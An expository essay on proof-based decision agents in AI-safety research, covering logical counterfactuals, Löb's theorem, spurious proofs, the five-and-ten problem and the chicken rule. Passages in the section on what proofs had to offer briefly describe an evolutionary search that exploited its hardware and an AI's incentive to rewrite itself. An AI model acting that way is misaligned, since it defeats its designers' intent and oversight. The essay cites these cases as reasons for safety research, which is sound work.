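# Why AI-safety researchers moved from proof-based agents to probabilistic logical reasoning

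## Agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves

A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that decides what to do by searching for formal proofs. For each available action, it looks for a proof that taking the action would lead to a particular outcome, and then it takes the action with the best outcome it has found. From about 2010, such agents were studied by a small group of researchers, many of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The researchers wanted to define a good decision exactly, because they doubted that anyone could vouch for a very capable machine's decisions without such a definition.

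Between 2015 and 2017, AI-safety researchers shifted their attention to agents that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and learn from experience. The shift was gradual, and MIRI's 2014 research agenda had already listed reasoning under logical uncertainty as an open problem. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out, such as the value of a distant digit of pi. Researchers nevertheless used proofs as a working tool first, because of a puzzle about actions that an agent never takes.

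### The action the program does not take

Suppose an agent is a deterministic program running inside a world that is also a deterministic program. The code then determines the one action the agent will return. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a 2015 conference paper from MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein ask what "would happen" if the program selected a different action. This is logically impossible, just as 2 + 2 cannot equal 5. But the agent has to compare actions to make a decision, and it will take only one of the actions it compares. A claim about what would follow if a program returned something other than what it does return is called a logical counterfactual.

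Philosophers already had two well-developed ways to predict what an action would lead to. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes a certain action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in a longer companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, and that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Causal decision theory, the academic standard, represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and traces the effects downstream. This works for many problems, but Soares and Fallenstein think it fails when another part of the world depends on the same computation as the agent's choice, because cutting the arrows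 leaves that part unchanged.

The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Because the prediction has already been made, causal decision theory treats it as fixed and recommends taking both boxes, so an agent that follows the theory gets $1,000. A Newcomblike problem is any choice whose payoff depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's own decision. The predictor can be imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

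### What arithmetic can prove about a program

Proof-based agents need a formal system to prove theorems in, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms mention only numbers, addition and multiplication, but PA can also express statements about programs. A program is a finite text, so one can encode it as a number, and each step of its run is then an arithmetical operation on such numbers. "Program A returns 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove. Proofs are also finite texts, so "PA proves P" is a statement of arithmetic too, and PA can prove theorems about what PA proves.

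A program can also refer to its own source code by including instructions for reconstructing its own text, which it can then use. Programmers call this quining, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it is always possible. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who did much of the early work on proof-based agents, uses the same device in his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. They describe the smallest decision problem he could think of, in which an agent is offered chocolate. The sentence U means that the agent gets the chocolate, and the sentence A means that it answers "yes". U is true exactly when A is true, and A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies U. The definition of A mentions A, but only inside an encoded quotation, and a standard result called the diagonal lemma shows that such sentences exist. PA proves "A implies U" directly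 from the definition of U, so A is true and the agent gets the chocolate. If the offer is reversed, so that "no" earns the chocolate, then A is false as long as PA is consistent, and U is true again. The agent gets the chocolate either way, although both sentences were fixed from the start.

This success is rather surprising, because in classical logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Anyone who can prove that P is false can therefore prove "if P then Q" for every Q, which logicians call the principle of explosion. If an agent in fact takes action 1, then "if the agent takes action 2, it gets a million dollars" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets nothing" are both true, so their truth doesn't show what action 2 would have led to. A proof-based agent relies only on the conditionals that PA can prove, and the approach depends on PA being unable to prove most of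 the silly ones.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits what PA can prove about its own proofs. It states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P" for some statement P, then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement can be trusted only if it can prove the statement itself. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If PA could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

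This limit can be useful for an agent that reasons in PA about its own program. An outside observer can often work out what the agent will do by assuming that PA is consistent. The agent cannot make that assumption inside PA, so it cannot use the same argument to rule out any of its actions in advance. Löb's theorem also makes some statements provable. If PA proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA proves the statement itself. Researchers later used this result to get different programs to cooperate, but it also explains the spurious proofs that can lead an agent to choose badly.

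### The algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein state the proof-based procedure in a few lines. Here A() is the agent's program, which returns an action, and E() is the environment's program, which contains the agent and returns an outcome. The arrow means "implies".

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o":
            return a
return the first action in alphabetical order
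```

The outer loop goes through the outcomes from most to least preferred. For each outcome, the inner loop goes through the available actions and checks whether PA proves that the action implies the outcome. The agent returns the first action for which PA proves this, since the search has already ruled out a proof that any action leads to a better outcome. If PA proves no such implication for any action, the last line returns a default.

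The procedure uses no probabilities, and the only information it uses about the agent's preferences is the order of the list. Checking for a proof takes the most computation. An ordinary computer may search forever when no proof exists, so the procedure as written needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops.

The procedure can take a description of any agent as input, but the important case is when that agent is the procedure itself. A() is then defined as the result of running the search on E() and A(). Kleene's theorem permits this circular definition, which turns a method for evaluating agents into an agent.

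### Playing against a copy

Two identical deterministic programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each has the information that the other is identical. Each must cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. If both cooperate, each scores 2. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores 0.

| Outcome sought | Action tried | Does PA prove that the action implies the outcome? |
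|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | No. If the agent cooperates, so does its copy, and the outcome is 2. |
| 3 | D | No. If the agent defects, so does its copy, and the outcome is 1. |
| 2 | C | Yes. The search stops and the agent cooperates. |

The proof at the third step is short. The environment runs the same program twice, so PA proves that if A() = C, then both players cooperate and, by the payoff rules, the result is 2. Once the procedure finds this proof, it never checks whether defection leads to 1.

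The two refusals above it need more justification than the table gives, because of explosion. If PA could prove that the agent does not defect, it could also prove that defecting leads to 3, or to anything else. Suppose PA did prove, for either action, that the action leads to 3. The search would stop and return that action, making the conditional's premise true. But its conclusion would be false, because an outcome of 3 requires the two programs to play differently, and identical programs never do. PA would therefore have proved a false statement. As long as PA proves only truths about numbers, no such proof exists, and the search goes on to mutual cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein take the general form of this argument from a MIRI report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

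Causal decision theory recommends defection instead. It assumes that the agent cannot affect the copy's move and that the copy cooperates with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 2*p*. Defection yields 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2*p* + 1. Defection is therefore better by one point whatever the value of *p*, so both copies defect and get 1. As Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge, many decision theorists, including David Lewis, think this is the rational choice even against a perfect copy. Others reply that the two moves must match, so the only possible payoffs are 2 and 1. The two sides disagree about whether an agent may hold its copy's move fixed while varying its own. The proof-based agent cannot do this, because PA contains no proof that the two programs differ. Its choice also doesn't depend on the copy's payoff;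 it cooperates because cooperation provably gets it more.

The same search also applies to a blackmail case in the longer of the two papers. A researcher has obtained an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after studying the code and becoming confident that the agent will pay. Here the search ranges over policies, which are rules for responding to whatever the agent observes. The two policies are to pay or to refuse when the demand comes, and the outcomes to check, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, in that order. Refusing provably leads to 0, because the researcher studies the same program, predicts that it will refuse, and doesn't release the virus. Paying does not provably lead to 0, because a researcher who foresees payment releases the virus.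 The search therefore returns "refuse" at the first outcome. A causal decision theorist who sees the virus already at work would pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million.

The example is meant to show that refusing looks odd once the demand has arrived. An updateless agent chooses the response that would have looked best before its present observation. Soares and Fallenstein call their procedure proof-based updateless decision theory because it chooses in this way.

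### From a forum to a research programme

Most of these ideas first appeared in posts and comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started in February 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* describes it as the main place in the following years for discussing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its successor, updateless decision theory.

In August of that year, Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI that has access to its own source code S and must choose an output for a given input. Dai suggested asking what follows from S returning each possible output. Any program that calls S will receive that output, as will any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. The physical universe can count as one more program that runs S. The agent should pick the output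 that makes the relevant programs run the way it prefers.

Dai's agent worked out those consequences with a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplied probabilities for the likely effects of each output. The design from which proof-based agents descend was therefore probabilistic, but Dai did not say how the subroutine arrived at its probabilities. He wrote that handling mathematical uncertainty was an open problem, and the subroutine stood in for a solution.

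In August 2010, Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* described a deterministic program `agent()` inside a deterministic program `world()`. The agent knows the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that a given action implies a given payoff, then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, `world()` calls the agent once to fill the boxes and once to hand over the money. The agent can prove, without examining its own code, that taking only the second box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so it takes only the second.

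Slepnev warned readers that the reason this works is "very weird". Most of the theorems the agent proves have false premises, since it will take only one action. But the theorem it acts on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting. If the agent derived a contradiction from an imagined action, it could also derive an arbitrarily high payoff from that action, and so would take it. Taking it would make the premise true, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. The consequences of the actions not taken therefore look coherent to the agent, even though they are, strictly speaking, impossible.

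He wrote that his own contribution was the specific formalisation, which built on Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control". That idea built on Dai's theory, which in turn built on Yudkowsky's. A few weeks later, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) explained how an agent can control a world program that takes no inputs, even though its output is already determined. Nesov argued that the agent does not know the output but can settle facts about its own decision by deciding, and that it thereby also settles whatever follows logically from the decision, anywhere in the world program. He also credited Slepnev with showing that such an agent can find the proofs it needs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. LessWrong's reference entry, *Ambient decision theory*, defines the approach as the variant of Dai's theory that replaces the mathematical intuition module with first-order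 logic.

In December 2011, Slepnev became a research associate of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. That month, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he and Nesov replaced the limit on proof length with an oracle. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced Benson-Tilsen's analysis of agents that search for proofs in a known order, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote up the approach for an academic audience around the same time.

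### What proofs had to offer

Slepnev's clearest improvement on Dai's agent, whose central subroutine was unexplained, was to specify every part. A reader of Slepnev's post could check, line by line, what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and why.

A comment under that post shows why a less strict substitute for proof search would not work. The commenter imagined using a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements and is judged by how little probability it gives to false ones. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the function assigns 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent did not take action 1. The function did well by the commenter's standard, yet the agent received 995 less than it could have.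 Someone replied that "making true statements isn't the same as making provable statements". In 2010 this was a reason to prefer proofs, but it was also early evidence that probabilities alone would not solve the problem of evaluating actions the agent does not take.

The second attraction was that nobody had to specify where the agent appeared in the world. Causal decision theory needs a graph with a single node for the agent's action, but a real agent consists of many transistors, perhaps spread over several machines. Soares and Fallenstein considered a graph with nodes for algorithms as well as physical events, and found it even harder to build. Someone would have to recognise that two devices run the same algorithm even when one of the programs is in another language or deliberately scrambled. In the proof-based version, the agent's proofs do this instead. Nesov illustrated this with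 a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a program called `agent2()`, which looks nothing like `agent()` but always returns the same answer. If PA can prove the two equivalent, the agent takes the prediction into account without anyone having labelled `agent2()` as a copy.

Even at the time, a reader of Slepnev's post questioned how much this added. In simple worlds, where the calls to the agent are obvious, one could replace each call with a fixed action, run the program and pick the action that scored best. The reply conceded that proof search added "not much" there beyond spotting disguised copies of the agent. The post was meant to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself could still consider actions it would not take.

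The same reader asked how anyone could use the theory as a guide to practical algorithms when the literal algorithm could not run even on toy problems. Slepnev had called his algorithm "implementable today in any ordinary programming language", which is true of the code but doesn't address the running time. The reply was "Of course it's all completely impractical." Slepnev writes in his slides that building efficient AI algorithms is not really a goal, and neither is modelling how people decide. He asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost", and what correct way of deciding is being approximated by practical methods. A commenter on the 2011 post described the aim as "trying to define mathematically what optimization means in the first place".

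Soares and Fallenstein defend that order of work on grounds of safety. They argue that good test results are not enough for a system that may meet situations its designers never imagined. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. The search ran on real hardware, and it turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They add that someone who cannot formally define the best decision is probably not ready to build heuristics for finding it. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* raises the more specific worry that an AI whose choices conflict with what it would have wanted beforehand has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

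None of these researchers considered the proof-based agent a finished theory. It can identify the best action only where a proof of a good outcome exists, and there may be no such proof in a world with real randomness. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a better understanding of logical uncertainty might help, but noted that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed. On his last slide before the questions, Slepnev listed how to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts as further work.

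## How a proof can make an agent choose badly, and the repairs tried

A proof-based agent can fail in a problem that contains no predictor and no copy of it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describe the agent and its universe with two short programs, which amount to the following:

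```
A():
    search, within a time limit, for a proof of some sentence
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x is larger than y
    return 5 if the search succeeds, otherwise return 10

U():
    return 5 if A() = 5, and 10 if A() = 10
```

The agent picks a $5 or a $10 bill and receives whichever it picks. It searches for a proof that the five is worth more than the ten, and takes the ten if it finds none. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none.

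### Deriving the wrong choice

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". PA proves P, even though its second half looks wrong.

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the proof is short enough for the agent to reach.
2. P has the form the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
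4. The agent has not returned 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well. P is therefore true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the same reasoning goes through inside PA. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The search has a time limit, so "provable" here means "provable within the limit", and step 6 needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. As a result, the conclusion holds only for long searches.

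PA has proved nothing false. It also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" directly from the universe's code, and the two statements about the ten are compatible as long as the agent doesn't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a certain outcome, where the conclusion holds only because the agent does not take the action. They stress that the error is stable. Thinking longer causes it, and the agent never takes the ten, so it never sees what the ten would have yielded.

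### Defaults, search order and short proofs

The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in favour of doing so, and otherwise takes the ten by default. If the bills' roles were swapped, the ordinary proof that the ten pays more would lead the agent to take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what both actions pay and then take the better one according to that proof, so its choice would depend on the order in which it searched. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the ordinary proof takes only a few lines in such a simple universe.

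That defence weakens when the universe is hard to analyse. Slepnev showed why in March 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory). He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem. In his example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks a proof supplied by a separate program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

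The supplier searches for a proof of the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If a proof exists, the supplier finds it and the agent takes action 1. The sentence is then true, because the agent takes no other action. PA can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA can prove the sentence itself. The agent accepts this valid proof and gets 5. Slepnev concluded that such an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to take arbitrary actions.

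The same thing can happen by accident, without a malicious supplier. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays the 10. An honest proof that the other action pays 10 has to follow that computation to the end. The spurious proof can stay short because it needs to show only that the agent takes action 1 and that action 1 pays 5. An agent designed to save time by looking first at actions with short proofs could therefore take the 5. Slepnev adds that if the long computation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof, so a good test result would not show that the agent's reasoning was sound.

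*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when search order causes the failure. Its agent has a halting oracle, so the length of a proof doesn't matter. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The Löbian argument depends on PA having information about this order, because a proof that the ten pays 0 guarantees that the agent records 0 only if the agent tests 0 before 10. If the guarantee held for every order, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

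For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list. If it records a false payoff, PA has proved that the action leads to two incompatible payoffs, and therefore that the agent does not take it. By the principle of explosion, PA can then prove that the action leads to any payoff, so the agent records whichever it tests first.

With the two bills, the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the ten if there is a tie. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the five if the first payoff it tests is 0 for the ten and above 0 for the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are.

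### Judging itself and judging other programs

The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe already searches in this way. But this protects the procedure only when it evaluates itself.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three actions, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The program under evaluation always returns Low, and the procedure has to name the best action available to it, which is High. But Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that this program never returns Med. Because a false premise implies anything, PA also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". The procedure therefore answers Med unless it tests High first. Soares and Fallenstein note that the same mistake can arise whenever PA proves that a program does not take some action. This includes every ordinary program that halts, because PA can prove each step of its run.

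The outcome is different when the procedure evaluates itself with a halting oracle. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action *a*, it would also prove, by explosion, that *a* leads to the best outcome on the list. The search would then stop during its first pass, at *a* or at another action that provably leads to the best outcome. It cannot stop at *a*, because the agent would then take an action that PA had proved it does not take. If it stops at another action, the agent gets the best outcome. If PA does not rule out any of the agent's actions, every implication the agent finds is genuine, because none can be proved by explosion.

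Soares and Fallenstein say that this follows from the consistency of PA. It requires the stronger assumption that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements about numbers, because the agent's choice depends on an oracle's answers, which PA cannot always reproduce. A reader had pointed out the same error in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

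An agent can find spurious proofs and still choose well. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev describes an agent that collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then takes the action with the best outcome found. A commenter pointed out that if this agent breaks ties in favour of taking the $10, PA can prove that it takes the $10 and therefore doesn't take the $5. The agent then also finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $10. This does no harm, because the agent gets $10 anyway. The commenter's corrected claim was that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. Another reader replied that "we don't need to eliminate all spurious counterfactuals, only the malignant ones".

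### The chicken rule

Before this analysis, Nesov had found a more direct repair, which became known as playing chicken with the universe. Under the chicken rule, an agent that can prove it will not take an action takes that action at once. Nesov's early wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies this rule first. It looks for a provable payoff for each action only if PA rules out none of them, and then takes the action with the highest payoff.

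Suppose that this agent faces the two bills and that PA proves that taking the $10 pays 0. PA also proves, from the universe's code, that taking the $10 pays 10. These payoffs are incompatible, so PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take it, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, it therefore cannot prove that taking the $10 pays 0. The rule breaks step 2 of the Löbian derivation above, because a proof of P now makes the agent take the $10 instead of the $5, and P is then false.

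The agent never uses the rule, but having it in the code prevents PA from proving what the agent will choose. For Slepnev, the benefit was a clear notion of optimality. His earlier agent had stopped searching at a maximum proof length, a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe's program determined. The new agent returns the action that PA proves to be best, if there is one.

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But the theorem about search order suggests that agents of this kind need something like it. Testing the highest payoff first has the same effect, because a proof that the agent will not take an action becomes a proof that the action leads to the highest payoff, so the agent takes it. Slepnev's agent that collects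 all provable implications also plays chicken in this way, without a separate rule. For agents that use probabilities, the nearest counterpart is exploration, which means taking each action with some small frequency.

The table shows which agents are vulnerable, assuming that PA is sound, that the payoff depends only on the action taken, and that PA can prove the payoff of each action.

| How the agent uses proofs | Can a spurious proof lead to a worse choice? |
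|---|---|
| Takes the $5 if a proof favours it, and otherwise the $10 | Yes, once the search is long enough |
| Acts on the shortest proof that compares the actions | Yes, if the honest proof is long |
| Acts on any valid proof supplied from outside | Yes |
| Has an oracle and records the first payoff proved for each action | Yes, for some search orders |
| Has an oracle and tries the best outcome first with every action | No, when it evaluates itself; yes, when it evaluates another program |
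| Has an oracle and collects every provable implication | No |
| Has an oracle and the chicken rule | No |

### Where the untaken action happens

Oddly, the chicken rule leads the agent to evaluate the actions it does not take by what happens in non-standard models of PA. A model of PA is any collection of objects that satisfies PA's axioms. The standard model consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while non-standard models also contain "numbers" larger than all of these. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model. An agent that looks for a proof that the five pays 5 is therefore checking, in effect, whether the five pays 5 in every model in which it takes the five. The chicken rule guarantees that, for each action, there is a model in which the agent takes it. If there were none, PA would prove that the agent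 does not take the action, and the rule would then make the agent take it.

The agent's program is the same in all these models, but it returns different actions because the models differ in which proofs exist. PA encodes proofs as numbers, and one of the extra numbers in a non-standard model can count as the code of a "proof" of something that PA does not prove. In general, the models in which the agent takes an action that it does not take in reality are those that contain a "proof" that it will not take it. The chicken rule then makes the agent take that action. So when the agent considers what would happen if it took the other bill, it is considering what would happen if PA proved that it would not take that bill and it took the bill for that reason.

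This makes no difference as long as the payoff depends only on the action. But suppose that action 2 gives 5, while action 1 gives 10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case it gives 0. If PA is sound, any agent that takes action 1 gets 10, including a program whose only instruction is "return 1". The agent with the chicken rule takes action 2 and gets 5. In every model of PA where it takes action 1, there is a proof that it will not, so action 1 gives 0. PA therefore proves, by another use of Löb's theorem, that action 1 leads to 0, and the agent prefers the 5.

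An agent that searched for proofs in a stronger system than PA would avoid this trap, but one can set a matching trap for the stronger system. The agent using PA also gets no sign of the problem, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action and the agent has chosen optimally by its own standard. Troll Bridge, a later problem, relies on a similar weakness.

### Shorter proofs as better counterfactuals

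Another approach was to look for a test to separate genuine implications from spurious ones. A spurious proof works by showing that the agent does not take an action, so a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested dismissing any conditional whose shortest proof refutes its premise. Someone replied that researchers had already considered the idea, and that adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat it.

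Scott Garrabrant later proposed a version of the idea at a MIRI workshop on decision theory. He conjectured that, for two statements φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not ψ", then ψ really would follow if φ were true. The conjecture had to stay informal because nobody had a definition of "really would follow", so people could only compare the test with their intuitions about examples. Most people at the workshop thought it must be wrong. When they couldn't find a good counterexample, they began calling it the "trolljecture".

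Sam Eisenstat then found one, which he sets out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():
    if A() is not 1, return 5
    otherwise return 10 when PA is consistent, and 0 when it is not

A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", otherwise return 2
```

PA proves that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1, even though PA is consistent and it therefore seems clear that the agent would get 10. The proof starts by assuming, within PA, that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. By the universe's code, PA must then be consistent. By the agent's code, the agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA can also confirm that the search succeeded, so it proves that A() = 1, and therefore that U() = 10. Since PA is consistent and proves both parts of the assumption, adding the assumption to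 PA cannot produce a contradiction. PA together with the assumption thus proves its own consistency, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do. The assumption therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

PA proves that action 1 leads to 0. It does not prove that action 1 leads to something other than 0, because there is a non-standard model in which PA counts as inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so in that model the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. It also implies that PA would then be inconsistent, as if the agent's choice could make PA inconsistent.

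In response to the possible objection that intuition is a poor guide to impossible situations, Eisenstat argues that even someone unsure whether the agent would get 10 or 0 should be surprised by a test that gives 0 with certainty. He traces the error to the step where the proof infers from the agent's action that its search must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause, since the search causes the action. Causal decision theory blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows into the action, but nobody had a good equivalent for logical facts.

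The example doesn't depend on unlimited search. If the agent checks only proofs up to some length *n*, the proof that action 1 leads to 0 remains short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. PA can now also prove that action 1 leads to 10, because a proof can trace the agent's computation and show that it takes action 2. But any such proof must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

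*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding the consistency of PA as a premise before comparing proof lengths. This gives the intuitive answer in Eisenstat's example, because the proof that action 1 leads to 10 takes a few steps, while the proof that it leads to 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built the idea into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, though this required a more general notion of a probability distribution.

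### A flaw in the formula or in "implies"?

Some of these agents are brittle, in that swapping the default action, reordering a list or adding a long computation to the universe can turn a good choice into a bad one. Defenders can reply that these are faults of particular formulas. Researchers identified which search orders were dangerous and proved that others were safe. In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the repaired agents take the ten.

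A simpler repair, which Benson-Tilsen mentions, is for the agent to work out what other programs, such as one that always takes the ten, would receive in its place. This gives the right answer for the two bills and would also identify High in the example with three actions. But if the agent imagines a different program in its place, its copies elsewhere in the universe still run the original one. The agent would lose the ability to deduce that its copies act as it does, which the researchers were unwilling to give up because it was the main reason for having the agent reason about its own program.

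Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem looks easy to a person because whoever writes it down has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe and can try different agents in its place. The agent itself cannot do this. They allow that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals, but people still manage to choose somehow. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think that they would have to be blind to take the $5. That absurd thought is harmless, but an equally absurd belief about the $10 can make a formal agent keep taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem because it shows that something about evaluating actions is still unexplained, even when the agent knows everything about its world, and not because they worry that future machines will choose the wrong banknote.

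Philosophers meet the same difficulty outside decision theory. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers the validity problem, the task of deciding whether a formula of logic is true under every interpretation. No algorithm can solve it. Jenny argues that the statement "if an algorithm could solve it, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem" is true, but that "if an algorithm could solve it, an algorithm could also decide every truth of arithmetic" is false. Both statements are true under the orthodox view of counterfactuals, because their shared premise is impossible, and the same holds if "if" is read as "implies".

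The charge of brittleness therefore applies to more than the original formula. Certain agents took the $5 because of how they searched for proofs, and better searches fixed that. But the repaired agents still treated "implies" as if it meant "would lead to", and the agent with the chicken rule still turned down an available 10. Eisenstat's agent does the same, even though it has neither a badly chosen default nor an unlucky search order. An implication can hold because the action brings about the outcome, or because the action would be evidence of some earlier fact, such as a successful proof search. PA does not distinguish these cases, which an agent must do to choose between actions.

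## Unlimited proof search and choices with no provable outcome

The repairs to the proof-based agent assumed that it could search through every proof, however long, and that these included a proof of each action's utility. The objections to these two assumptions are separate, though people often conflate them because both make the agent look impractical. Even an unlimited search may find no proof of an action's utility, and the agent may find every proof it needs within a strict search limit.

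### What the halting oracle does

The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe depends on establishing that certain proofs don't exist. Against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it must establish that there is no proof in PA of a payoff of 3 for either action before it looks for a payoff of 2. An ordinary computer that tried every string of symbols in order of length would never finish the search for 3, because it could never rule out that a later string is the proof.

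A halting oracle can determine when a statement has no proof. Given a program that lists proofs and stops only when it finds one for that statement, the oracle determines whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this for every program, so nobody can build the oracle.

Soares and Fallenstein call the requirement "forgivable", because they offer the procedure as a definition of choosing the best action, not as a practical algorithm. This is a fair defence, but only of the time and memory that the search would take. A mathematician can define the shortest route through a thousand cities without having a fast way to find it, and the definition still gives a standard for judging the routes people find. But even an oracle that reports whether a proof exists can't help if there is none. An oracle may not even be enough to compare the payoffs. *Rational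 vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post, points out that the agent of Slepnev and Nesov has to determine which of two proved payoffs is larger, and argues that the algorithm fails when payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers.

Researchers could often work out what an oracle agent would do without having one. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial, shows how to do this with provability logic, a small formal language with a symbol for "PA proves that". In its first example, a universe gives the agent 10 if it takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so leads to 10. "The universe gives the agent 10" and "the agent takes action 1" are equivalent, so we can replace the first with the second. The agent then takes action 1 exactly when PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the agent takes action 1". PA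 proves this because it is a tautology, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

With more complicated agents, the substitution leaves a formula that refers to itself. A theorem of provability logic guarantees an equivalent formula without the self-reference, and an ordinary program can find that formula and determine whether it is true. People could therefore calculate the choices of agents that nobody could run, as long as there were finitely many actions and outcomes and the agent used only facts about what PA proves.

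### FairBot

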